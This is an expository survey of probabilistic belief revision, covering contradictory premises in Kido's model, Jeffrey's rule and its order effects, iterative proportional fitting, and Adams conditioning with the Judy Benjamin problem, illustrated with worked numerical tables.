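With equal error rates, rain had probability 1 when r, w and not-w were listed separately and 0.4 when they were joined into one sentence. Some other groupings give values in between. Each list below is equivalent to "r and w and not-w" when its members are joined with "and". The probabilities use Kido's prior.

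| Premises | Best worlds | Probability of rain |
|---|---|---|
| r, w, not-w | r only, both | 1 |
| r, (w and not-w) | r only, both | 1 |
| (r and w), (r and not-w) | r only, both | 1 |
| (r and not-w), w | w only, r only, both | 0.67 |
| (r and w), not-w | neither, r only, both | 0.5 |
| (r and w and not-w) | all four | 0.4 |

In the fifth row, "r and w" is a single report, so a dry road makes the whole report false. Its claim about rain is then no evidence of rain. In the first row, the claim about rain is a separate report, so it is still evidence of rain even if the other two reports are false.

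Kido plots three conditional probabilities given different contradictory premises, and their limits are also 1, 0.5 and 0.4. The first is the probability of rain given r, w and not-w. The limit for a wet road given w and not-w is also 0.5, because that is the prior, so a reader can't tell how the premises were worded from the number alone.

Logicians noticed this dependence before Kido did. In *Reasoning under inconsistency*, Konieczny, Lang and Marquis point out that an inconsistent list and the conjunction of its members typically lead to different conclusions. They infer that the comma in a list of premises is a separate connective, a weak "and" that most formal systems use without defining. Between two sentences, it means "and" if they are compatible and "or" if they aren't, provided at least one of them is consistent.

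### Copies and consequences

Given r and not-r, the limit leaves the probability of rain at its prior of 0.4. Adding not-not-r, which is true in exactly the same worlds as r, raises it to 1, because rainy worlds then make two premises true and the others make only one. Repeating r would have the same effect in the 2023 paper, where sentences form a multiset, but not in Kido's 2024 paper, which treats the premises as a set, where a second r adds nothing.

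Konieczny, Lang and Marquis avoid this dependence on wording because they compare sets of true premises by inclusion instead of counting them. Under their rule, adding not-not-r to the premises r and not-r leaves r just as undecided. But the rule also gives two honest witnesses no more weight than one.

Comparing by inclusion still doesn't make the answer depend only on the premises' logical content. Adding "r or w" to r and not-r changes the answer, even though anyone who accepts r already accepts "r or w". The new premise is false in the world "neither", so only one premise is true there, while two are true in every other world. The limit and comparison by inclusion therefore both drop "neither", which raises the probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.67.

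### One limit or a limit after each premise

With a fixed positive error rate, the order of the premises makes no difference, because each premise contributes a factor and factors can be multiplied in any order. The order does matter if we take the limit after each premise. If r comes first, every world without rain has probability 0 in the limit. Not-r is then false in all the remaining worlds, so it has no effect and rain stays certain. If not-r comes first, rain stays impossible. The first premise always determines the result, whereas taking a single limit for both premises gives the prior of 0.4.

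This is the case of unequal error rates again, taken to an extreme. Let the two rates be ε₁ for r and ε₂ for not-r. Sending ε₁ to zero before ε₂ amounts to treating the first report as infinitely more reliable than the second, merely because it arrived earlier. (Jeffrey's rule has order effects too, for a different reason.)

A computer program that stored only its current probabilities would have this problem. After r and the first limit, the worlds without rain have probability 0, and no later report can raise that probability. To get the joint limit, the program has to keep the list of premises, or at least the power of ε for each world, which ranking functions record.

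### Witnesses who share a source

Two witnesses say that the road is wet and a third says that it isn't. If their errors are independent, a wet road requires one error and a dry road requires two, so in the limit the road is certainly wet. But if the first two repeat what the same neighbour told them, a dry road also requires only one error, the neighbour's, so the probability of a wet road stays at 0.5.

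In an intermediate case, the second witness repeats the first with probability κ and otherwise looks at the road. On a dry road, the chance that both say "wet" is about κε, instead of ε². On a wet road, the third witness wrongly says "dry" with probability ε. The factor ε cancels, so with a prior of 0.5 the probability that the road is wet tends to 1/(1 + κ) as ε goes to 0.

| Chance that the second witness repeats the first | Probability of a wet road in the limit |
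|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

Certainty requires κ to be 0 or to shrink to 0 along with ε. A 1% chance of copying hardly matters when the witnesses err 10% of the time, but when they err one time in a million, almost all the remaining doubt comes from copying.

Kido derives the independence of the reports from logic, but the derivation doesn't cover errors. Kido is stricter about other independence assumptions. Some methods save computation by assuming, for example, that wet grass and hot weather are independent given rain, and Kido objects that anyone who keeps strictly to the data should reject such assumptions because they rarely hold. The objection concerns the weather, but it seems to apply to the reports too, because ten observations of rain and roads contain no information about whether two witnesses talked to each other.

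### Reasons for equal rates and separate sentences

A defender of the limit can say that equal error rates express our ignorance of which report is less reliable. The argument also works without assuming that the rates are equal. Suppose we are unsure of the two error rates, e₁ for w and e₂ for not-w, and our uncertainty would be the same if the premises were swapped. The weight of a wet road is then P(w) times the average of (1 − e₁)e₂, and the weight of a dry road is P(not-w) times the average of e₁(1 − e₂). Swapping the premises turns one average into the other, so they are equal and the road keeps its prior probability, just as it does with equal rates. The symmetry holds whether we describe our uncertainty in terms of the error rates or their logarithms, so it doesn't depend on a choice of scale, as the answer about the two projectiles did.

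The argument works only if we would treat the premises as interchangeable. An eyewitness report of rain and the rule "if r then w" aren't interchangeable, since the rule fails on one of the four rainy occasions in Kido's data. The argument also doesn't show that the errors are independent. The distracted observer was equally unreliable about all three premises, yet the probability of rain stayed at 0.4.

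The other defence is that how the premises are divided into sentences is itself informative. If each sentence comes from a separate source, the rows of the table about joining and splitting describe different situations and should get different answers. In "r, w, not-w", three people each reported one premise. In "(r and w), not-w", there were two people, one of whom described both the rain and the road. In the last row, one person said something that can't be true, and we have no reason to believe any part of it.

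Treating each sentence as a separate source is sensible but crude. In the fifth row, the first person is either right about everything or unreliable about everything. Someone who misjudged the road from a distance may still have been right about the rain, in which case 0.5 is too low.

In a database, the sentence boundaries may also be accidental. A clerk can enter one newspaper paragraph as three lines or as one, and that choice is not evidence about the weather. The logic that Konieczny and colleagues built around the comma allows lists inside lists, so it can record sources explicitly, though somebody still has to specify which claims came from whom. Suppose one witness says that the road is wet and the day is hot, and another says that the road is dry and the day is windy. Putting the four claims in a single list makes it certain that the day is both hot and windy, whereas giving each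 witness an inner list implies only that one of them is right about everything.

### Evidence that is true in the same worlds

Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that wording and circumstances matter for consistent evidence too. Al and Betty each toss a fair coin, and we learn that at least one landed heads. The ratio definition makes the probability of two heads 1/3. Yablo accepts this if a sign only tells us that it isn't the case that neither landed heads. But suppose the coins land side by side, a curtain hides the right one, and we see that the left one landed heads without knowing whose it is. We have again learned that Al's or Betty's coin landed heads, but now the probability of two heads is 1/2.

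Yablo takes a second case from the philosopher Stephan Krämer. Your ankle hurts, and a sprain and a fracture each have probability 0.5, independently. If the doctor says "it's sprained", the probability of a fracture stays at 0.5. If the doctor says "it's sprained, or sprained and broken", the probability of a fracture seems to rise, although the two statements are true in exactly the same worlds. Yablo attributes this to the two facts in the longer statement, either of which the doctor might have detected. If each is equally likely to be the one detected, the probability of a fracture is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.75.

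The difference can be larger when the evidence has probability zero. In a puzzle by the philosopher Alexander Pruss, infinitely many people each roll a fair die without seeing the result. An angel tells them that all but finitely many rolled a six. This is true in the same worlds as "all but finitely many of the others rolled a six", because one die can't change whether the number of exceptions is finite. The second statement is only about the other dice, so it leaves your chance of a six at 1/6. Yablo argues that the angel's statement should raise it to at least 1/2.

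The usual objection is that these people have learned more than the sentence, and should condition on everything they learned. Yablo replies that a full description of the circumstances would be bafflingly complex, and that nobody could tell in advance how probable it makes each hypothesis. This seems too pessimistic for the simpler cases. In the curtain example, the extra evidence is just "the coin on the left landed heads", and the ratio definition then gives 1/2. In the ankle example, it gives 0.75 if a doctor who has found a sprain is three times as likely to use the longer phrase when there is also a fracture. That factor of three is hard to know, and Yablo's method replaces it with a judgement about what the doctor probably saw.

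Kido's model also conditions on reports as events, but the chance of a report in a given world depends only on whether the sentence is true there. "Sprained" and "sprained, or sprained and broken" therefore get the same factor in every world, and the probability of a fracture stays at 0.5 after either. Kido's limit changes when we divide the same content between two sentences differently, but not when we replace a sentence with an equivalent one. Anyone who defends the first behavior by saying that wording is informative needs to explain why the wording within a sentence should not matter.

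## Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence

Kido's model starts from an error rate and works out how probable each sentence becomes. People often know that probability better than the error rate. Someone who glances at a road at dusk may be 80% confident that it is wet without knowing how often such glances mislead. Ordinary conditioning can't use that 80%, because no sentence about the road has become certain. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, using the example of judging the colour of a cloth by candlelight.

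### The rule and its condition

Jeffrey's rule works on a *partition*, a list of sentences E₁, …, Eₙ of which exactly one is true in every world. These sentences are the *cells* of the partition. Experience gives each cell a new probability qᵢ, and the new probability of any sentence A is

new P(A) = q₁ × P(A|E₁) + … + qₙ × P(A|Eₙ).

The conditional probabilities on the right are the ones from before the update. For the glance at dusk, the cells are w and not-w, with new probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. With Kido's prior, rain has probability 0.6 given a wet road and 0.2 given a dry one. The new probability of rain is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52, up from 0.4. If the glance had made wetness certain, the second term would have been zero and the rule would have given 0.6, as ordinary conditioning does.

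The rule rescales the probabilities of the worlds in each cell by a separate factor. The total probability of the wet worlds rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a factor of 1.6, and that of the dry worlds falls from 0.5 to 0.2, a factor of 0.4.

| World | Prior | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| w only | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| r only | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| both | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.48 |

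Jeffrey points out in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that the rule is correct if and only if the experience leaves every P(A|Eᵢ) unchanged, a condition called *rigidity*. The axioms alone imply that the new P(A) is the sum over i of the new P(A|Eᵢ) times the new P(Eᵢ), and rigidity lets one replace the new conditional probabilities with the old ones. If the glance also took in people with open umbrellas, rain would become more probable given a wet road than before. Rigidity would then fail for w and not-w, and the partition would need more cells. A partition into single worlds always satisfies rigidity, since P(A|world) is 0 or 1 and can't change. But then one has to assign a new probability to every world, which Jeffrey describes as starting over from scratch.

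Observers can't always describe exactly what they perceived in a sentence they could condition on. Jeffrey gives an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. You are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare. You know that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and you give each a probability of about 0.5. After hearing the voice, you give Gielgud about 0.9. Something definite in the sound justified the change, but hardly anyone could put it into words, and it isn't irrational to be unable to say what it was.

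In *A Unified Characterization of Belief-Revision Rules*, Dietrich, List and Bradley (2014) tell a similar story about the economist Kotaro Suzumura, who received a phone call about a lectureship from a man with a thick accent. Suzumura thought it was an offer but was unsure enough to ring someone else to check. Ordinary conditioning would require giving him prior probabilities for all the sounds he might have heard on the call, including accents he had never heard before. Jeffrey's rule requires only a new probability that he had got the job. But the rule doesn't explain where that number comes from, so it relies on a judgement that the noisy model would at least break into parts.

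Dietrich and colleagues also derive the rule from two axioms. The new beliefs must satisfy the input, and they must keep every conditional probability on which the input is silent. Suppose the input counted as silent on a conditional probability whenever it was compatible with every value of that probability. The input "w has probability 0.8" would then be silent on the probability of "both" given "both" or "r only", which would have to stay at 0.75. The same would hold for every similar comparison between a wet world and a dry one, so all four worlds would keep their old proportions, w would stay at 0.5, and the new beliefs would not satisfy the input. Dietrich and colleagues prove that, with three or more worlds, no rule that covers all of Jeffrey's inputs can satisfy both axioms on this reading. They therefore use a stricter test of silence, under which the second axiom preserves only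 the proportions within each cell, as rigidity does.

### Conflicting probabilities for one sentence

Jeffrey's rule requires the new probabilities of r and not-r to add up to 1. If one source makes r 90% probable and another makes not-r 90% probable, the two figures add up to 1.8, so they can't form a single input.

Jeffrey's rule can apply two conflicting inputs in sequence, but the last one determines the final probability of rain. If rain starts at 0.4, inputs of 0.9 and then 0.1 leave it at 0.1, while the reverse order leaves it at 0.9. The second update erases the first because it rescales each cell to its target probability. It erases the prior probability of rain for the same reason, so the first order would also have ended at 0.1 if rain had started at 0.001. Sources that agree don't reinforce each other either, since a second source that puts rain at 0.9 leaves it at 0.9. Making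 the conflicting inputs more extreme doesn't remove the dependence on order. As 0.9 is replaced by 0.99, 0.999 and so on, and 0.1 by 0.01, 0.001 and so on, the final probability of rain approaches 1 or 0, depending on which input came last.

Jeffrey's rule extends ordinary conditioning to uncertain evidence but not to impossible evidence. If rain has a prior probability of 0, then P(A|r) is 0/0, and no factor can raise 0 to 0.9. Dietrich and colleagues therefore define the rule only for inputs that give probability 0 to every cell whose prior is 0. They also require the cells to be non-empty, which rules out "w and not-w".

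### Final probabilities and strengths of evidence

In the noisy model, by contrast, with an error rate of 10%, a report of r multiplies the odds of rain by 9, and a report of not-r then divides them by 9, which restores the prior.

| Reports so far | 0.9 as a final probability | Bayes factor of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| r | 0.9 | 0.857 |
| r, then not-r | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| not-r | 0.1 | 0.069 |
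| not-r, then r | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Every step in the last column is also a Jeffrey update. Since the chance of the report depends only on whether r is true, it can't change any probability conditional on r or on not-r, so rigidity holds. If the evidence multiplies the weight of cell Eᵢ by bᵢ, the matching input is

qᵢ = bᵢP(Eᵢ) / (b₁P(E₁) + … + bₙP(Eₙ)).

The input for rain is 3.6/(3.6 + 0.6), or 0.857, for the first report of r. If a report of not-r follows, the input is 0.4.

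The two columns use the same rule but hold different things fixed. A Bayes factor measures how strong the evidence is, whereas qᵢ is the resulting belief, which also depends on the prior. The same qᵢ can therefore result from weak or very strong evidence. Lowering the probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.1 takes evidence with a Bayes factor of 6 against rain, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.1 takes a factor of 81.

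The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned the Bayes-factor reading into a method called *virtual evidence*. One imagines an extra event, such as "I had this impression", specifies only how probable it would be in each cell, and then conditions on that event in the ordinary way. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) proves that multiplying all these probabilities by the same constant does not change the result, so only their ratios matter.

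A medical example from that paper shows how much the interpretations can differ. One person in a hundred has a disease. The test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. A clinician isn't certain of having read the result correctly and is "80% sure" that it was positive.

- If 0.8 is the final probability of a positive result, Jeffrey's rule gives the disease a probability of 0.8 × 0.154 + 0.2 × 0.001, or about 12%.
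- If the impression is four times as likely after a positive result as after a negative one, virtual evidence gives about 3%.

Positive results are rare, with a prior probability of just under 6%, so an impression with a Bayes factor of 4 raises the probability that the test was positive to only about 20%. The right answer depends on whether the clinician already allowed for this rarity when saying "80%". People asked how sure they are probably don't always know whether they are reporting a final probability or the strength of the evidence. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) reports experiments in which confusing the two led to vastly different results. Peng, Zhang and Pan (2010), in *Bayesian Network Reasoning with Uncertain Evidences*, distinguish them by name, calling final probabilities "soft evidence".

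### The dispute over order

When two inputs concern different partitions, their order can matter, even though the later one doesn't simply erase the earlier one. For example, suppose that, starting from Kido's prior, one experience sets the probability of rain to 0.9 and another sets the probability of a wet road to 0.1.

| Order | Rain | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| rain to 0.9, then wet road to 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
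| wet road to 0.1, then rain to 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.23 |

Diaconis and Zabell proved in 1982 that the order makes no difference exactly when updating on either partition leaves the probabilities of the other partition's cells unchanged. This condition fails here, because raising the probability of rain to 0.9 also raises the probability of a wet road from 0.5 to 0.71.

Many philosophers considered this a defect in the rule, since the same evidence should lead to the same beliefs regardless of the order in which it arrives. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, accepts that principle but says the complaint also assumes that the same evidence always produces the same new probabilities, which Wagner calls "profoundly mistaken". It is mistaken because the new probabilities depend on all the evidence so far, not just on the latest experience, as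 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already told Jeffrey in letters of the late 1950s.

Hartry Field worked out in 1978 what should stay the same instead, and Wagner restates his answer in terms of Bayes factors. When the evidence about rain comes first, it raises the probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.9, a Bayes factor of 13.5. The evidence about the road then lowers the probability that it is wet from 0.71 to 0.1, a factor of about 22 against wetness. To receive the same evidence in the opposite order, one applies these two factors, not the targets 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of a wet road then falls from 0.5 to 0.04, and the evidence about rain raises it to 0.1. The probability of rain ends at 0.79, as in the first row of the table above. Wagner shows that identical Bayes factors are always sufficient for the order not to matter. They are also necessary under a mild condition on how the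 cells overlap, which holds here because all four worlds have positive priors.

Jeffrey tried to simplify Field's measure by using the ratio of a cell's new probability to its old one, without comparing cells. This can produce probabilities above 1. In the first row of the table, the probability of a dry road rises from 0.29 to 0.9, a factor of about 3.1. Multiplying the prior of 0.5 by this factor would give a dry road a probability of 1.54. Jeffrey later repaired the method by rescaling the results so that they add up to 1, but he never published the correction, so Wagner published it.

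In 1980, Daniel Garber objected to Field that if a glance at the road has a fixed Bayes factor above 1, repeated glances in the same poor light would push the probability of a wet road towards certainty. With a factor of 9, three glances take it from 0.5 to 0.999. Wagner thinks this objection led philosophers to neglect Field's mathematics. But it seems to count only against Field's assumption that a given stimulus always has the same effect, which the mathematics doesn't need. A second glance in the same light will mostly repeat the errors of the first, so its factor should be close to 1.

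Marc Lange defended Jeffrey's rule in 2000 without converting anything into Bayes factors. Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, summarises his argument that reversing the order of the numbers doesn't reverse the order of the experiences behind them. Somebody who moves from 0.71 to 0.1 has had a different experience from somebody who moves from 0.5 to 0.1, so the two rows of the table describe different evidence and may properly differ. Cassell replies that this saves the rule but leaves it with a problem that ordinary conditioning doesn't have. If the numbers fed into the rule are not themselves the evidence, then the rule either fails to commute its inputs or commutes inputs of the wrong kind.

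This has some merit. One person can tell another that "the road is wet", and each can condition on it. They can't share a final probability of 0.1 in this way, because it already depends on the first person's prior. They can share a Bayes factor, and Wagner's *uniformity rule* generalizes this: two people have learned the same thing exactly when the odds between worlds change by the same factors for both. For example, someone who moves from 0.4 to 0.857 on rain and someone who moves from 0.1 to 0.5 have both received a factor of 9. Petersen (2008), in *Comments on Carl Wagner's Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity*, doubts that identical learning amounts to this. The mathematics shows that Bayes factors make updates commute, but one needs a further argument that they are what "the same evidence" means.

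### Satisfying several inputs at once

One can also avoid the order effect by requiring the final beliefs to satisfy all the inputs at once. *Iterative proportional fitting* applies Jeffrey's rule to each input in turn and repeats the cycle as often as necessary. With rain at 0.9 and a wet road at 0.1, the first round ends with rain at 0.79. Later rounds bring both probabilities closer to their targets, converging on a distribution that gives "r only" 0.802, "neither" and "both" 0.098 each, and "w only" 0.002. Starting with the other input gives the same result. If some distribution meets all the targets without giving probability to worlds that had none in the prior, the procedure converges on the one closest to the prior, as measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

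When no such distribution exists, the procedure never settles. For example, if the one case of rain with a dry road in Kido's prior is changed to a wet road, "neither" has probability 0.4, "w only" 0.2, "both" 0.4 and "r only" 0. It then never rains without the road getting wet, so a wet road must be at least as probable as rain. Inputs of 0.9 for rain and 0.5 for a wet road conflict with this. As the probability of "w only" shrinks toward 0, the procedure ends up alternating between two distributions. "Both" has 0.9 and "neither" 0.1 after each fit to the rain input, and they have 0.5 each after each fit to the road input.

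Computer scientists and statisticians have studied this case using tables with prescribed row and column sums. Aas (2012), in *Limit points of the iterative scaling procedure*, notes that with one set of row targets and one set of column targets, the procedure can alternate between at most two distributions. Convergence towards them can be slow, and Aas gives an efficient algorithm for finding both. *Iterated proportional fitting procedure and infinite products of stochastic matrices* (2016) locates the conflict by comparing the total target of a group of rows with the total target of the columns where those rows have any weight. In the example, rain has a target of 0.9, but all its weight lies in the "wet" column, whose target is 0.5.

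Inputs can also conflict when every world has a positive prior probability. The premises r, "if r then w" and not-w can't all be true, though any two can. If each has probability 0.9, then each is false with probability 0.1, so the probability that at least one is false is at most 0.3. But at least one is false in every world, so that probability must be 1. Fitting the three inputs in turn, starting from Kido's prior, leads to an endless cycle of three distributions.

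| Input just fitted | r | if r then w | not-w |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| if r then w | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| not-w | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Fitting each premise sets its probability to 0.9, which then falls as the others are fitted. "w only" again loses all its weight. It makes only one of the three premises true, while every other world makes two true, so the remaining worlds are the best worlds that the limit selects. The limit divides the weight among them in proportion to their priors, which gives rain a probability of 0.5. The noisy model with a 10% error rate gives 0.486 in one pass, regardless of the order of the premises.

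Vomlel (2004), in *Integrating inconsistent data in a probabilistic model*, observes that the procedure "tends to come to cycles" when inputs conflict, and proposes an algorithm that converges even then. A simple way to get convergence is to update the current distribution on each input separately, average the results, and repeat. For the three premises, this settles on 1/3 each for "neither", "r only" and "both", so that every premise has probability 2/3. The result treats the inputs evenly, but any other prior that gave these three worlds some weight would have led to the same answer. This averaging method is a form of expectation maximisation, a standard algorithm for fitting a model to incomplete data, and *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) describes Jeffrey's rule as central to that algorithm.

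Smoothing methods also adjust the inputs. Before each fit, they move the target part of the way towards the current probability and keep the new target, so the conflict shrinks with every round. Peng, Ding and colleagues, in *Bayesian Network Revision with probabilistic constraints*, combine smoothing with iterative fitting for Bayesian networks, which store a distribution as a graph of dependencies between variables. Their method also covers inputs that conflict with the graph, such as a target that makes two variables dependent when the graph treats them as independent.

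The compromise that smoothing reaches can depend on how far the targets move. For the two sources that put r at 0.9 and at 0.1, a simple version that moves each target halfway settles on 0.467, the average of the two targets and the prior of 0.4, whichever source comes first. If the targets move a tenth of the way, the result is 0.495, and if they move nine tenths of the way, it is 0.418. The size of the step therefore affects how much the prior counts against the evidence, as well as how fast the algorithm runs.

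## Adams conditioning: learning a conditional probability

Jeffrey's rule takes new probabilities for the cells of a partition, but people also learn conditional probabilities. A road engineer might report that the road gets wet on nine rainy days in ten. This gives a new value for P(w|r) without information about how often it rains. Richard Bradley proposed a rule for such inputs in *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2005). The rule is called Adams conditioning after Ernest Adams, whose logic of conditionals inspired it.

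### The rule

Let p be the old probabilities, and let q(C|A) be the value just learned for the probability of C given A. For any sentence X, the new probability is

new P(X) = P(A and C and X) × q(C|A)/p(C|A) + P(A and not-C and X) × q(not-C|A)/p(not-C|A) + P(not-A and X).

The rule multiplies the probability of each world where A and C are both true by one factor, multiplies the probability of each world where A is true and C is false by another, and leaves the other worlds' probabilities unchanged. With Kido's prior, P(w|r) is 0.75. If the engineer's report raises it to 0.9, the factors are 0.9/0.75 and 0.1/0.25.

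| World | Prior | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| w only | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| r only | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| both | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.36 |

The probability of rain stays at 0.4, because the new weights of the two rainy worlds still add up to that. The probability of a wet road rises from 0.5 to 0.56. Adams conditioning changes a conditional probability and keeps the probability of its condition, which is the opposite of what Jeffrey's rule does.

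### Judy Benjamin

The standard test case is a story van Fraassen published in 1981. Judy Benjamin, a soldier on exercise, is lost in an area divided into Red and Blue territory. Each territory contains a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and Judy gives each of the four quadrants probability 1/4. A duty officer tells her by radio that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area.

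Douven and Romeijn, in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, list three requirements that seem right. The probability of Headquarters given Red should become 3/4. Probabilities conditional on Blue, or on either of the Red quadrants, should not change. The probability of Red should not change either, since the message contains nothing that seems relevant to it. Adams conditioning satisfies all three. It multiplies the probability of Red Headquarters by (3/4)/(1/2), which gives 3/8, and the probability of Red Second Company by (1/4)/(1/2), which gives 1/8. Blue stays at 1/2.

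Douven and Romeijn point out that Jeffrey's rule can handle such messages, although van Fraassen's example had seemed to show otherwise. One applies the rule to the partition into Blue and the two Red quadrants, with inputs 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8. Adams conditioning is then a special case of Jeffrey's rule in which the probability of one cell is fixed in advance. The message doesn't supply the 1/2, so someone has to judge that the message is irrelevant to the question of Red or Blue.

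A rival approach is to choose, from the distributions that satisfy the message, the one closest to the old distribution. The usual measure of closeness is relative entropy, which gives Blue a probability of about 0.533. The formulas in *Learning From Conditionals* (Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2019) give 0.517 under the Hellinger distance and 0.556 under the chi-squared divergence. All of these measures reproduce Jeffrey's rule when the input is a new probability for a single sentence, so agreement with that rule doesn't help to choose among them.

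Relative entropy isn't symmetric, so exchanging the old and new distributions in its formula gives a different quantity, the *inverse* relative entropy. Douven and Romeijn show that minimising it yields exactly the results of Adams conditioning. Eva and colleagues add a reason to prefer it. They require people to adopt the new beliefs that they expect, given their old ones, to be most accurate, using a measure of accuracy by which everyone expects their own beliefs to do best. In the family of measures that reproduce Jeffrey's rule, only the inverse relative entropy also meets this requirement. This is a better argument than the intuition about Judy alone, though it won't persuade anyone who rejects either condition.

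McCutcheon's *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin* raises a more direct objection to minimum relative entropy. If the officer always reports only the odds between the two Red quadrants, minimum relative entropy raises the probability of Blue unless those odds are exactly even. Someone who knows that almost any message will make Blue more probable should have raised its probability before hearing the message.

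Ordinary conditioning can also produce the answer 1/2. In *Probability Update* (2013), Grove and Halpern have Judy condition on the officer's report itself. For this she needs a prior over the probabilities the officer might hold, and they treat all distributions over the four quadrants as equally likely. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) reports that each Blue quadrant then stays at 1/4 whatever the odds. It also cites a proof by Seidenfeld that, under very weak conditions, minimum relative entropy cannot match conditioning in any richer model of this kind. McCutcheon objects that the uniform prior is unrealistic. Under it, the officer's probability for Blue is over 390 times as likely to lie between 0.267 and 0.268 as below 0.001, although an officer with good evidence for Red would have a probability for Blue near zero. Lukits disputes the answer 1/2, arguing in *The principle of maximum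 entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) that an intuitive approach to the case supports the entropy method.

### When the antecedent should change

Adams conditioning never changes the probability of the antecedent (the "if" part), but sometimes learning a conditional should change it. In one of Douven and Romeijn's cases, a jeweller has been robbed and shot, possibly by different people. Kate thinks that Henry may be the robber but doubts that he could shoot anyone. An inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him. Kate sensibly becomes more confident that Henry is not the robber, and keeps her probability for the consequent, that he shot the jeweller, unchanged.

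Eva and colleagues describe a scientist, Lena, who learns that one of her hypotheses makes a certain experimental result much more probable than she had thought. If she already expects that result, the hypothesis becomes more probable. If she expects the opposite, it becomes less probable, and if she has no view, its probability stays the same. They propose first deciding what the message implies about the antecedent, adding that as a second constraint, and then minimising inverse relative entropy. Douven and Romeijn instead vary the measure of closeness, using weights that reflect how reluctant a person is to change each probability. Both proposals leave the decisive step to judgement, and Bradley thinks the same is true of conditioning rules in general.

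Adams conditioning assumes that an input shouldn't change beliefs on which it is silent, which is one of the two axioms that Dietrich and colleagues used for Jeffrey's rule. The officer's odds are compatible with any probability of Red, even when the rest of Judy's beliefs are held fixed, so the input is silent on Red. Dietrich and colleagues prove that Adams conditioning is the only rule that satisfies both axioms for inputs of this type. Their theorem applies to Kate only if the conditional probability is all she has learned, so it doesn't apply if her prior opinion of Henry affects what she takes the inspector to be telling her.

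### Combining it with other updates

Bergstra uses Adams conditioning to analyse what a court should do with an expert's figures. In a town with 150 green taxis and 850 blue ones, a witness says a defendant left in a green taxi. The court initially assumes such witnesses name the right colour 80% of the time, which makes the probability of a green taxi 12/29, or about 41%. An expert then reports better figures. The witness would say "green" with probability 0.9 if the taxi was green and 0.1 if it was blue.

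The court can adopt each figure by Adams conditioning and then condition on the testimony. Bergstra proves that the order of the two Adams steps doesn't matter, and that the final probability of a green taxi depends only on the ratio of the two figures. With a ratio of 9, that probability is 1.35/2.2, or about 61%. Figures of 0.45 and 0.05 would give the same result.

This fails if the court conditions on the testimony too early. If it adopts only the expert's figure for green taxis and then conditions, the probability is 44% when that figure is 0.9 and 28% when it is 0.45, because the old figure for blue taxis is still in place.

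By a further theorem, adopting both figures by Adams conditioning and then conditioning on the testimony gives the same distribution as conditioning on the testimony and then using Jeffrey's rule to set the probability of a green taxi to 61%. The theorem requires every combination of taxi colour and testimony to have positive probability. Bergstra doesn't claim that courts must use Adams conditioning, since many other transformations would also adopt the expert's figures and leave the prior probability of a green taxi unchanged.

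### Certain conditionals

Suppose the officer tells Judy that if she is in Red territory, she is certainly in the Headquarters area. Under the classical meaning of "if", this rules out only Red Second Company. Deleting that quadrant and rescaling the other three gives Blue probability 2/3. The Adams formula with q = 1 instead moves that quadrant's probability to Red Headquarters, so Blue stays at 1/2.

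| Odds for Headquarters if Red | Blue, by Adams conditioning | Blue, by minimum relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.533 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.654 |
| limit as the odds grow | 0.500 | 0.667 |

Van Fraassen used the certain case to defend relative entropy. If certainty about Headquarters raises Blue to 2/3, a smaller rise at odds of 3 to 1 is not surprising. Douven and Romeijn reply that people don't always treat a conditional they are certain of in this way. In their example, Sarah and Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel, outside if it is dry and inside if it rains. Marian learns that a wedding party will take the inside area if it rains, and tells Sarah that if it rains, they can't drink inside. This gives Sarah no reason to think rain less likely.

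Eva and colleagues argue that Sarah learns more than the conditional, because she can infer that something will make the inside area unavailable. Suppose rain has probability 0.4 and a wedding, independently, has probability 0.1. Deleting only the worlds with both rain and drinks would lower the probability of rain to 0.04/0.64, or about 6%. If Sarah also conditions on the wedding, the probability of rain returns to 0.04/0.1, or 40%. This diagnosis seems right, and it keeps deletion as the rule for conditionals learned with certainty.

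But if we use deletion at certainty and Adams conditioning everywhere else, the probability of Blue stays at 1/2 even for odds of a million to one, then jumps to 2/3 at certainty. Dietrich and colleagues' axioms have the same consequence. Their theorem for Adams conditioning excludes certainty here, because every learned value must be positive unless the antecedent and consequent are incompatible. But "Headquarters is certain given Red" allows exactly the same distributions as "Red Second Company has probability 0", which is an input for ordinary conditioning, where the axioms require deletion. Eva and colleagues state that minimising inverse relative entropy also gives 2/3 at certainty. However, the inverse relative entropy is infinite for every distribution that gives probability 0 to a quadrant with a positive prior, so minimising it cannot select one.

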